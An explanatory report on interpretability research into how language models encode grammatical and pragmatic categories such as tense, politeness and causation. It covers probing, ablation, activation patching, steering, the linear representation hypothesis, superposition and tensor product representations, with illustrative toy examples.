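# How language models represent grammar and pragmatics internally: the search for linguistic features

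## Linguistic categories and the hidden states of a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in a text. Nobody gives it a grammar, yet it makes verbs agree with their subjects and writes requests to strangers more carefully than requests to friends. Linguists describe such regularities with categories such as past tense, plural, polite, and causal. This report describes research on whether anything inside the model corresponds to these categories, and whether the model relies on it when it writes.

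"She drives her car" and "She drove her car" form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the category under study, here tense. A model will probably continue "She drove her car to the station and" with "parked" rather than "parks", so it must carry the tense forward in some form. Where in the model do the two sentences differ, and is the difference the same for every verb, so that whatever separates "drove" from "drives" also separates "jumped" from "jumps" and "went" from "goes"?

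How language models represent grammar bears on an old dispute among linguists about how much grammar a learner needs to have built in. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) argues that experiments on models could constrain theories of how people acquire language, provided that researchers control what the models learn from and intervene on their internal states, but it calls the evidence so far tentative. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) examines questions, relative clauses and similar constructions, in which a word such as "who" appears away from the place where it belongs, and finds that models treat them in similar ways internally. It also reports effects of word frequency and context, and argues that these could motivate changes to standard theory. Many linguists remain unpersuaded.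 *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), a reply to commentaries on the pair's earlier article, rejects the inference that a system cannot be linguistically competent because it learns statistics from strings of words.

Interpretability researchers approach the question by trying to work out what a trained network computes. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) hoped that reverse-engineering models would help explain safety problems and even anticipate new ones. Grammar is convenient for practising this kind of work because linguists have already classified how sentences differ, and anyone who claims to have found "past tense" in a model can test the claim on new sentences. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed,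 frames the issue as a choice between linguistic abstraction and surface-level statistical patterns.

### Levels of description and three test cases

Linguists divide their subject into levels. Morphology concerns the forms of words, such as "drive" and "drove". Syntax concerns how words combine. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", for example, the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun "cabinet". Semantics concerns literal meaning, such as that anyone who drove a car drove a vehicle. Pragmatics concerns what a speaker uses a sentence to do in a particular situation. For instance, "It's cold in here" can be a request to shut the window. Discourse concerns the links between stretches of text, as when "so" in "The road was icy, so she drove slowly" marks the second clause as a result of the first.

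The borders between linguistic levels are partly conventional. *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 145 phenomena into morphology, syntax, semantics and pragmatics, and places causality under semantics. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) uses a test collection with a separate category for discourse, which includes predicting relations between clauses. A finding about "semantics" in one study may therefore concern what another calls discourse, so it is safer to compare individual categories than whole levels.

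Tense, politeness and causation are useful to consider in that order because each depends on more of the surrounding text and situation than the one before. English marks tense on a verb in nearly every full clause, and tense has few possible values, so it should have a simple internal counterpart if any category does.

Politeness is a relation between a speaker, a hearer and a request. "Could you possibly close the window?" makes the same request as "Close the window", but is more polite because it combines the question form, a modal verb and an adverb. The same words can also be impolite, since "Could you possibly be quiet?" is rarely courteous. A model that detected only the words "could" and "possibly" would therefore get many cases right without representing politeness.

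Causation poses a different kind of difficulty. It relates two clauses, one giving the cause and the other the effect. In "The road was icy. She drove slowly," the ice caused the slow driving. As in this example, the relation may have no marker, and the markers that exist are often ambiguous. "Since," for instance, can indicate either time or cause. A single quantity that rises whenever a passage is causal would not show which clause is the cause.

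Tense, then, should be the easiest of the three to find as a single internal quantity and causation the hardest, but an early result does not fit this prediction. Jing and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks a model's internal vectors into many learned parts) to isolate components of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, and then manipulated them. They scored how much these changes affected the text compared with changes to random components, and report 46.9 for politeness, 12.0 for causality and 8.3 for past tense. The score measures influence on the text rather than how compactly the model stores a category, so the result does not refute the prediction, but it is a reason not to take the order for granted.

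### Hidden states, directions and projections

A model receives text as tokens, which are pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token. Rarer words are split into several, and not always where a linguist would divide them. Millière notes that GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token by itself. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state.

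Layers do not overwrite this vector; they add to it. For GPT-J, an open model of 2021, Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, write the step as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the output of attention and m(l) that of the MLP. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a channel through which layers communicate: each layer reads from it and writes to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

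In a model that predicts the next word, each hidden state depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the hidden states for "She" are identical in the two sentences. They first differ at the verb, because "drives" and "drove" start from different vectors, and attention can then carry that difference to "her" and "car". Some verbs, however, have the same form in both tenses. In "Every night they put the car away" and "Last night they put the car away", "put" starts from the same vector, so any difference in tense has to come from the context, through the model's layers.

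Researchers look for the difference along a direction, which is a fixed vector in the space of hidden states. Individual entries of a hidden state are a poor place to look because they need not mean anything alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that read from and write to it, without changing what the model does. The projection of a hidden state on a direction is a number that measures how far the state extends in that direction. For a direction of length one, it is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries.

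Suppose hidden states had only three entries and the past-tense direction were (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the hidden state for "drove" were (5, 5, 3), its projection onto this direction would be 0.6 × 5 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4. The table gives this and other invented values.

| Word | Hidden state | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| drives | (2, 5, −1) | 0.4 |
| drove | (5, 5, 3) | 5.4 |
| jumps | (−1, 2, 1) | 0.2 |
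| jumped | (2, 2, 5) | 5.2 |
| goes | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 |
| went | (1, 4, 0) | 0.6 |

The state changes by (3, 0, 4) from "drives" to "drove" and by the same amount from "jumps" to "jumped". Past tense is therefore one direction for these two verbs, and the projection separates their present and past forms. The change from "goes" to "went" is (0, 4, 0), so the projection is the same for both forms. If real models resembled the first four rows, tense would be a single direction, as the linear representation hypothesis holds for many concepts. If each verb instead had its own direction, as "go" does in the last two rows, the model would still distinguish every present form from its past but would have no general representation of past tense.

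### Reading, removing, swapping and adding

Researchers can learn a good deal about a language model without examining its hidden states. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 studies of syntax in models, gives the example of "Many girls insulted", after which a competent model should assign a higher probability to "themselves" than to "herself". Such tests show that a model draws a distinction. To find out how, researchers study its hidden states in four ways.

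In the toy example, labelling every projection above 3 as "past" classifies "drove" and "jumped" correctly. In practice, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on labelled examples to find the best dividing line, while the model stays fixed.

In ablation, researchers remove information from a model's hidden states to test whether the model needs it. For example, subtracting the past-tense component from the vector for "drove" leaves (1.76, 5, −1.32), whose projection onto the past-tense direction is zero. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses a refined version, concept erasure, which removes only the concept of interest and compares the model's predictions before and after. If the model then confuses "parks" and "parked", researchers infer that it needed the removed information to tell them apart. However, ablation reveals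 which parts are necessary, not which are sufficient, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) cautions. It can also push a model into states that ordinary text never produces, making it fail for reasons unrelated to the category.

Swapping, or activation patching, avoids some of this trouble because the replacement is a state the model has actually produced. A researcher runs the model on "She drives her car", replaces only the verb's hidden state with the one from "She drove her car", and checks whether the continuation shifts to the past tense.

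Finally, researchers add a direction to a word's hidden state. Adding five times the past-tense direction to the state for "drives" gives (5, 5, 3), the state for "drove". Researchers call this steering when they do it while the model generates text. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) took the average difference between the hidden states of "-ing" forms and "-ed" forms and added it to the hidden states of words like "jumped". In most of the models they tried, their classifier then labelled the word an "-ing" form. They measured success with the classifier, not with the text the model went on to write, so the experiment shows that the categories lie along a few directions but not whether the rest of the model responds when a hidden state is moved along them.

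### Four questions to ask of a result

Inflection, meaning the grammatical forms of a word such as past tense or plural, can clearly be decoded from a model's hidden states. In English, Li and Subramani obtained accuracies of about 0.9 to 1.0 with a linear classifier at practically every layer, in models from BERT (2018) to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 (2024). Accuracy was higher with the residual stream than with attention outputs alone. But decoding succeeds so often that it does little to distinguish between hypotheses. Graichen and colleagues found that 85% of 147 probing studies recovered the syntactic information being tested, with no marked difference between easy and hard phenomena. The models' behaviour does differ between phenomena, however. On a standard set of English minimal pairs, median scores were above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that also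 involve meaning, such as the reference of pronouns.

*Is it one direction?* Older word-vector models, which gave each word a single fixed vector, encouraged a simple answer: the step from "walk" to "walked" ran parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam". The hidden states of current models are less tidy. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, examined the contrast between nouns and verbs, using 78 English word forms that occur as both, such as "walk". They split the average hidden state of word i in class c into four terms:

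M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is what the word keeps in both uses, β(c) is what all nouns or all verbs share, and γ(i, c) is what is specific to that word in that class. If the difference between noun and verb were the same for every word, γ would be zero. In the six models they tested, γ accounted for 10% to 25% of the structure, and β for 4% to 8%. After they removed the shared direction, a classifier working within one word at a time could still tell noun uses from verb uses in the largest model of each of the two families, with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.94, where guessing gives 0.50. Nouns and verbs therefore differ along a common direction, but a good deal of the information about class lies outside it. The experiment did not test whether tense behaves the same way, and the models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

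A result on morphology supports the same conclusion. For relations such as singular to plural, Xia and Kalita predicted GPT-J's answer about 90% of the time by multiplying a word's middle-layer hidden state by one matrix per relation. Adding one fixed vector per relation did not work. Unlike a fixed vector, a matrix can move each word by a different amount. But their method connects a middle layer with the model's final output, so it describes how the model gets from one form to another and does not show how the model stores tense or number at a single layer.

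A classifier may detect information in the hidden states that has no effect on what the model writes next, and only an intervention can rule this out. Researchers have most neglected the question of whether the model uses the information. In the review by Graichen and colleagues of work up to July 2025, only 19% of the studies intervened on the model.

A direction that represents a grammatical category should work across words, constructions and languages. A past-tense direction that works for "jumped" should also work for "went" and for verbs that were rare in training. It should work in questions such as "Did she drive her car?", where "did" carries the past tense. In "If she drove her car tomorrow", the verb has a past form but refers to the future, so a direction for past form and a direction for past time would give different results. The evidence across languages is thin. In the review,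 69% of the articles tested only English, and 30% of the results concern BERT, which is now mostly of historical interest. Li and Subramani also included Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. Inflection could be decoded in all of them, with slightly lower accuracy in Turkish, where words take many endings and a large share of the forms are rare. Because each language was decoded separately, this result doesn't show whether a direction found in English would also work in Turkish.

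## Why a grammatical category might be a direction, and why it might not

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents high-level concepts, such as past tense or the language of a text, as directions in the space of its hidden states. If it is true, researchers can read a linguistic category with a projection and change it by adding a vector, as in the toy example with "drives" and "drove". The idea began with older word-vector models. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". The same change also linked other pairs, such as "uncle" and "aunt".

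Researchers have since used "linear" for several different claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates them. One claim is that the differences between paired words all point the same way. Another is that a linear probe can measure a concept, and a third is that adding a vector changes the concept and leaves everything else alone. The paper proves that these claims go together under certain assumptions, starting from the way a model chooses its next word.

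### What a model gains from a constant offset

After the last layer, a model has one hidden state λ for the context so far. It also has an output vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The score of a token is the dot product of the two vectors (the multiply-and-add calculation behind a projection), and the probability grows exponentially with the score:

P(y | context) ∝ exp(λ · γ(y))

Dividing the probability of "walked" by that of "walk" gives

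P(walked) / P(walk) = exp(λ · [γ(walked) − γ(walk)])

so the model's preference for the past form depends only on how the hidden state lines up with the offset between the two output vectors.

Suppose this offset is the same vector d for every verb. After "Yesterday she", λ · d should be large. If it equals 3, "walked" is about 20 times as probable as "walk", and the same ratio holds for "jumped" and "jump". It also holds for "went" and "go", since each token has its own vector regardless of spelling. A layer that detects "yesterday" can then write one vector into the residual stream without information about which verb is coming, and rare verbs benefit from what the model learned on common ones. If every verb had its own offset, a single hidden state would have to line up with thousands of them at once, and the model would have to learn each offset from that verb's own occurrences.

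The definition in the 2023 paper requires only that the offsets point the same way, not that they be equally long, so a past context can favour some past forms more strongly than others.

A vector added to λ to change the tense should not change the verb, so its dot product with d must be positive and its dot product with the offset between "walk" and "jump" must be zero. In general, d itself does not meet both conditions, so the direction that reads tense and the direction that changes it can be different vectors. Training also does not fix the angles between directions, because applying an invertible matrix to all the hidden states and a compensating one to the output vectors leaves every probability the same. This transformation keeps parallel offsets parallel but can change the angle between perpendicular ones. Park and colleagues therefore define a new measure of angle, the causal inner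 product, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. With this measure, the reading and changing directions are the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

These arguments show only that constant offsets would help a model, not that a trained model has them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) goes further and argues that the next-word objective and gradient descent, the usual training method, both favour linear encoding. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them, which makes the question less dependent on the particular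 model.

Park and colleagues looked for the offsets in LLaMA-2, an open model released in 2023. They tested 27 concepts, including the change from a verb to its "-ed" form and from a singular noun to its plural. For each concept, they estimated a direction from all the word pairs except one, then checked whether the remaining pair lined up with it better than random pairs did. It did for every concept except the change from a thing to one of its parts. When they added the male-to-female vector to the hidden state after "Long live the", "queen" became the most probable next word and "king" fell out of the top five.

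The test is narrower than the hypothesis. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that the test covers only two-way contrasts between single tokens, and that one pair can differ in several concepts. For example, "walked" is both the past tense of "walk" and the participle in "has walked". The 2023 paper also leaves out the middle layers, where the model does not compare hidden states with output vectors. The argument from dot products is weaker in those layers, so it is less surprising that Houghton and colleagues found much of the noun–verb difference to be specific to each word.

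### Categories with three values, two values or one

A single line cannot accommodate past, present and future. If the output vector for the present form lay halfway between the other two, its score would always be their average, and the model could never make the present the most probable of the three. To favour each in turn, it needs vectors that form a triangle. (English forms its future with a separate word, "will", so the example simplifies.)

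Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, turned this into a general theory. They give each value, such as "is past" or "is present", its own vector, with a length as well as a direction. A word's projection on that vector should equal a fixed positive number if the word has the property, and zero if it does not. The contrast between past and present is the difference between their vectors. When contexts can give the values any mixture of probabilities, the vectors form the corners of a simplex, a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. When one category lies inside another, the step from the broader to the narrower, such as from "animal" to "mammal", should be perpendicular to the broader category's vector. They tested the theory on Gemma, a small Google model from 2024, with 957 concepts from WordNet,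 a database of word meanings. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, have since estimated such vectors for tense and aspect.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the perpendicular steps and the polytopes (simplices and shapes built from them) appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. In a reply, Park reported that when the group estimated the vectors from separate portions of the data, the perpendicular steps disappeared for shuffled words and remained for real ones. This is a good answer about hierarchy, but it helps less with the simplex, because any three points that are not on one line form a triangle. The theory also predicts that individual words cluster at the corners, which would be easier to disprove.

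Grammatical number raises a different question. English adds "-s" for the plural and nothing for the singular, whereas Italian has an ending for each, as in "gatto" and "gatti". Linguists call a category privative when only one value carries a mark and the other is simply its absence. In two-valued marking, both carry one. A model could follow either pattern, whatever the spelling does. If c is what "cat" and "cats" share, p a plural vector and s a singular vector, the possibilities are

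| | "cat" | "cats" | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privative | c | c + p | p |
| Two-valued | c + s | c + p | p − s |

Word analogies cannot distinguish a privative number feature, where only the plural is marked, from a two-valued one, where singular and plural are both marked, because the offset between them is constant either way. Removing the plural direction p from the representation of "cats" could distinguish them. This would leave "cat" if the feature is privative, and a noun with no number if it is two-valued. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for evidence.

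A privative category also needs no opposite, which matters outside grammar. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that definitions based on contrasting pairs do not extend naturally to a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, for which Anthropic researchers found an SAE latent in 2024. Causation is closer to the Golden Gate Bridge than to tense, since it is hard to name the opposite of a causal link.

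### More categories than dimensions

A space with d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model has to represent far more than a few thousand properties. It can do so if the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues explored this idea in 2022 under the name superposition, and Grindrod (2026) summarises it in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*.

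A simple example of superposition is three properties represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first property is present, with strength 1, the projection is 1 on its own direction and −0.5 on each of the others. A network that treats negative values as zero therefore detects only the first property. If two properties are present at that strength, the projection is 0.5 on each of their directions and −1 on the third, so the network still detects the right two, but at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and the network detects nothing. Superposition therefore works when few of the properties that share a space occur together.

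Directions for different properties interfere with each other much less when the space has more dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length one is typically about 0.016 in size, and a hundred other properties present at once would disturb a reading by about 0.16. Because of this interference, the hidden state of a singular noun will usually have a small non-zero projection on the plural direction, which is not evidence of plurality.

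On this account, common categories should have cleaner directions than rare ones. A model uses tense in almost every sentence, so interference with it would worsen its predictions almost everywhere. A rare construction can share its space with other rare properties with little effect on the model's overall performance.

### Which noun is plural?

"The dog chases the cats" and "The dogs chase the cat" each contain one plural noun. If a model represents a sentence in one hidden state by adding a vector for each concept, it adds the vectors for dog, chase, cat and plural in both cases, and their order doesn't affect the sum. A large projection on the plural direction then shows that one of the nouns is plural, but not which one. The verb ending distinguishes these two sentences, but in the past tense both would use "chased".

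A model may be able to avoid the problem by storing "plural" at the token for "cats" and using attention to retrieve it from there when needed. The problem arises only when a single hidden state has to represent the whole clause.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) makes the same objection using sequences of numbers. A sum of concepts cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. One remedy is to give "plural subject" and "plural object" separate directions. But doing this for every word in every syntactic position would take an enormous number of directions, and nothing would connect the plural direction for subjects with the one for objects.

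They turn instead to tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Each piece of content is a filler, each position is a role, and both have vectors. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role, and the representation is the sum over all the pairs:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Suppose singular is (1, 0) and plural is (1, 2), and the roles of subject and object are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the subject's entries written first, a singular subject is (1, 0, 0, 0) and a plural object is (0, 0, 1, 2). The sum for "The dog chases the cats" is (1, 0, 1, 2), and for "The dogs chase the cat" it is (1, 2, 1, 0). Adding the number vectors without their roles would give (2, 2) for both sentences. An operation called unbinding recovers the object's number by multiplying the sum, T, by a vector whose dot product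 is 1 with the object role and 0 with the subject role. For the first sentence, the result is (1, 2), or plural. In a real model, the roles need not occupy separate entries, as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula, followed by a linear map, to hidden states for 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. In three language models, they used the final-layer state at the full stop. They then derived a sparse autoencoder from the fitted formula instead of training one. Its latent for "linguist as subject" undoes the linear map, unbinds the subject role and compares the result with the filler for "linguist". They scored the latents on pairs of sentences, only one of which contained the concept, by counting how often the latent was more active on that sentence; chance is 50%.

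| Model | Variance the formula explains | Ordinary SAE | SAE trained with labels | SAE derived from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 94.11% | 99.78% | 94.92% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 64% | 93.97% | 99.85% | 99.32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 97.94% | 99.45% | 99.92% |

The fair comparison for the derived SAE is the SAE trained with labels, because both start from the list of 159 concepts, while the ordinary SAE has to discover them. The derived SAE closely matches the one trained with labels in two of the three models. It also explains 98% to 99% of the variance in the hidden states, but this supports the theory less than it seems to, because an SAE can give each latent any strength, while the formula can only mark a pair as present or absent. Under that restriction, a quarter to a third of the variance is left unexplained.

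Their swapping experiment bears on whether the models use this structure. They gave each model prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", replaced a hidden state with the one from a prompt about a linguist, and measured how far the answer moved towards "linguist". They then repeated the swap with a hidden state computed from the formula. The effects of the two replacements correlated at 0.9998 or higher in all three models.

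A plain list of directions, one for each word in each position, could have passed these tests too. The theories differ over combinations missing from the fitting data. If "linguist" never appeared there as an object, the list would have no vector for it in that role, while the filler-role formula could build one from the filler and the role. Zhang and McCoy held out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, and the formula still explained 95% of the variance in sentences with the missing combinations, against 97% in ordinary test sentences. They tested embedding models, which compress a text into one vector for search, not models that generate text. Every noun in the sentences was singular and every verb followed "will", so the paper does not show whether models bind number or tense in this way.

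Some concepts may not fit a single direction because they are inherently multi-dimensional. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work on such concepts by Engels and colleagues (2024). The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, but a line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. Linear methods can also miss information that a network uses, so a failed probe is poor evidence that a model lacks a category. One of Zhang and McCoy's small recurrent networks (an older design) reversed sequences of six numbers without error, but a linear probe identified the first number in only 59% of cases. When they replaced the network's own state with the filler-role approximation, the output was still correct more than 99.9% of the time.

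### Are the parts also parts of meaning?

If hidden states are sums of interpretable directions, word meanings might be built from parts too, with "king" combining royal, masculine and leader, for example. Philosophers have long argued over such views. Holists hold that a word's meaning depends on relations among the expressions of a language, perhaps all of them. Atomists hold that each meaningful unit has its meaning independently of the others. Word vectors seemed to favour holism because they place words according to similarity of meaning, but the millions of latents that sparse autoencoders produce seemed to undermine it.

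Grindrod argues that SAE latents do not show that word meanings are built from smaller units of meaning. Someone could print every English word, cut each page into ten columns and reuse identical columns to rebuild many different words, but the columns would not be units of meaning. Likewise, successful reconstruction alone does not make SAE latents units of meaning. He also examines the four latents that were noticeably active in a small model for "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. One responds to forms of "grow", another to "-ing" endings, a third to words that predict "me" or "myself", and the last to verbs about the body. The "grow" latent carries almost all of the word's core meaning, so the latents barely decompose it. He concludes that latents are further units alongside words, and that holists can add them to the same network of similarities.

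A linguist would also divide "growing" into "grow" and "-ing", so the example works as an analysis of word form, even though it fails as an analysis of word meaning. Similarity doesn't decide between the views either, since words that share parts would also end up close together. Grindrod shows that holism can accommodate the latents, but not that they support it.

His position also depends on the latents being countable. There is always another direction between any two, and if every such direction had a meaning, the network would need infinitely many nodes. He replies that nothing meaningful lies halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning", though he allows that words like "tall" are matters of degree. Politeness is also a matter of degree, so a point halfway between polite and impolite is meaningful.

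### Predictions for tense, politeness and causation

The argument from dot products applies most directly to tense, because many English verbs have single-token past forms. It predicts a nearly constant offset between present and past forms at the end of the model. The theory of categories with several values predicts that past, present and future form a triangle when the future is included. The filler-role account makes the same predictions for simple sentences, but not for "She says that he left" and "She said that he leaves". Each of these has one past verb and one present verb, so a state that represents the whole sentence must also record which clause has which tense.

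A single direction could represent degrees of politeness, with a larger projection meaning a more polite request. But no pair of words like "walk" and "walked" defines that direction. The definition in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also requires that moving along a concept's direction leave the probabilities of other concepts unchanged, and "Could you possibly close the window?" is not only more polite than "Close the window" but also a question. In a dialogue between a rude customer and a courteous waiter, the filler-role account predicts that the model binds politeness to speakers, whereas a single sum would show only that someone was polite.

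The accounts differ most on causation. "She slept badly because she was tired" and "She was tired because she slept badly" contain the same words and the same relation, but cause and effect are swapped. If causation were a direction, both sentences would have the same projection onto it. If models instead bind clauses to the roles of cause and effect, unbinding the cause should give "she was tired" for the first sentence and "she slept badly" for the second, and swapping the two clauses between those roles should change the model's answer to why she slept badly. No comparable prediction follows from holism for any of the three categories, because the same network of similarities can exist in spaces with different directions.

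## Reading grammar from hidden states with trained classifiers

Probing, or training a small classifier to predict a linguistic category from hidden states, was one of the first methods researchers used to look for grammar inside neural networks. Probes for grammatical categories usually succeed, but since 2019 researchers have argued about whether this success reveals something about the model or only about the probe.

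### Training and testing a probe

A researcher runs a model over text in which linguists have labelled every word, and saves each word's hidden state at one layer. The researcher then trains the probe on most of these states and tests it on the rest. For a category with two values, the simplest probe computes

P(past | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels more probable. The weights w are a direction, and b sets the point along it at which the answer changes from present to past.

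The six invented hidden states from the first section can illustrate such a probe. Suppose training gives w = (1, 1, 3) and b = −4.5.

| Word | Hidden state | w · h + b | Probability of "past" |
|---|---|---|---|
| drives | (2, 5, −1) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| drove | (5, 5, 3) | 14.5 | above 0.99 |
| jumps | (−1, 2, 1) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| jumped | (2, 2, 5) | 14.5 | above 0.99 |
| goes | (1, 0, 0) | −3.5 | 0.03 |
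| went | (1, 4, 0) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The probe labels all six words correctly, even though the vector from "goes" to "went" differs from the one the other two verbs share. An accurate linear probe therefore shows only that a flat boundary separates past from present forms, not that adding the same vector turns every present form into its past.

The fit could also be an accident, since four adjustable numbers can easily separate six points by chance. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, and the probe has a weight for each, so it can fit many more chance patterns. Researchers therefore test a probe on examples, and preferably verbs, that were not in its training data.

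For a category with more than two values, the probe has one set of weights per value and picks the value with the highest score. Li and Subramani found their weights by ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each row of X is the hidden state of one training word, and the matching row of Y has a 1 in the column for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the penalty on large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. A non-linear probe, usually a small MLP, adds a layer of intermediate units between the hidden state and the answer, so it can separate labels with a curved boundary.

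### The order of layers in BERT

Researchers train a probe at every layer to find out where in a model a category becomes readable. The best-known study of this kind is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, published in 2019 by Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick. It examines BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap.

They used a format called edge probing, in which each task is to label one or two stretches of a sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) illustrates it with the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand". The probe should label "brand" as a noun, "Disney" as the name of an organisation, and "Disney" and "it" as referring to the same thing.

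The probe receives a weighted mixture of all the layers and learns the weights along with the task. Averaging the layer numbers with these weights shows roughly where the model represents the category. If a three-layer model had weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the location would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.2. In BERT, parts of speech had the lowest location, followed by sentence structure, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and the reference of words like "it". Older language software used a separate program for each of these tasks and ran them in the same order, which is what the paper's title refers to.

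An average location can hide a wide spread, and the order has not held up well as a general law. According to Li and Subramani, Jingcheng Niu and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2022 and argued that depth alone does not explain the pattern. Li and Subramani also cite a 2024 study in which Linyang He and colleagues probed GPT-2 with minimal pairs. They could decode syntax from the first third of the layers, but morphology was harder to decode than pure syntax, which does not fit a progression from word forms to sentence structure. The order is best treated as a historical finding about BERT, although researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to look for similar stages in Llama.

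### Syntax as distance

Labels attached to single words leave out most of syntax, which concerns how words are connected. Linguists often draw these connections as a dependency tree, where each word attaches to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet rusted", "keys" attaches to "rusted" and "cabinet" attaches to "keys", while "the" and "to" attach to their nouns. "Cabinet" is next to "rusted" in the sentence but two links away in the tree.

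John Hewitt and Christopher Manning proposed a probe for whole trees in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). It uses one matrix B for all sentences and computes a squared distance between the hidden states of any two words i and j:

d(i, j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training adjusts B to make these squared distances match the number of links between words in trees that linguists have drawn. Suppose the three content words of the example have the hidden states (0, 0, 4) for "rusted", (1, 0, −2) for "keys" and (1, 1, 3) for "cabinet", and that B keeps only the first two entries.

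| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance between hidden states | Squared distance after applying B |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys – rusted | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| cabinet – keys | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| cabinet – rusted | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the full space, "cabinet" is closest to "rusted", as it is in the text. After B removes information irrelevant to syntax, the distances match the tree. Linking the closest words first, and skipping any link that would close a loop, gives keys–rusted and cabinet–keys. The distances do not show which word of a pair depends on the other, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe, in which the squared length ‖Bh‖² should equal a word's depth in the tree. In this example the same matrix happens to work for both probes, giving depths of 0 for "rusted", 1 for "keys" and 2 for "cabinet".

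The distances have to be squared because of Pythagoras' theorem. If every link is a step of length one, perpendicular to all the others, then two links span a distance of √2, and the squared distance equals the number of links. The probe recovered most of the links in English sentences from BERT's hidden states, many more than from an untrained network.

If a model represents syntax this way, it may be a mistake to look for a "subject" direction in a single word's state. The structure would lie in the differences between words' states, within the part of the space that B picks out. But distance alone can't distinguish the chaser from the chased in "The dog chased the cats", because both nouns are one link from the verb.

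Later probes therefore also use the direction of the step. In 2020 Ethan Chi, Hewitt and Manning applied B to the hidden states of a multilingual BERT and found that the steps between linked words tend to group by type of relation, such as subject or object. In 2024 Pablo Diego-Simón and colleagues published a "polar probe", which is trained so that the distance between two words indicates whether they are linked and the angle indicates the type of relation.

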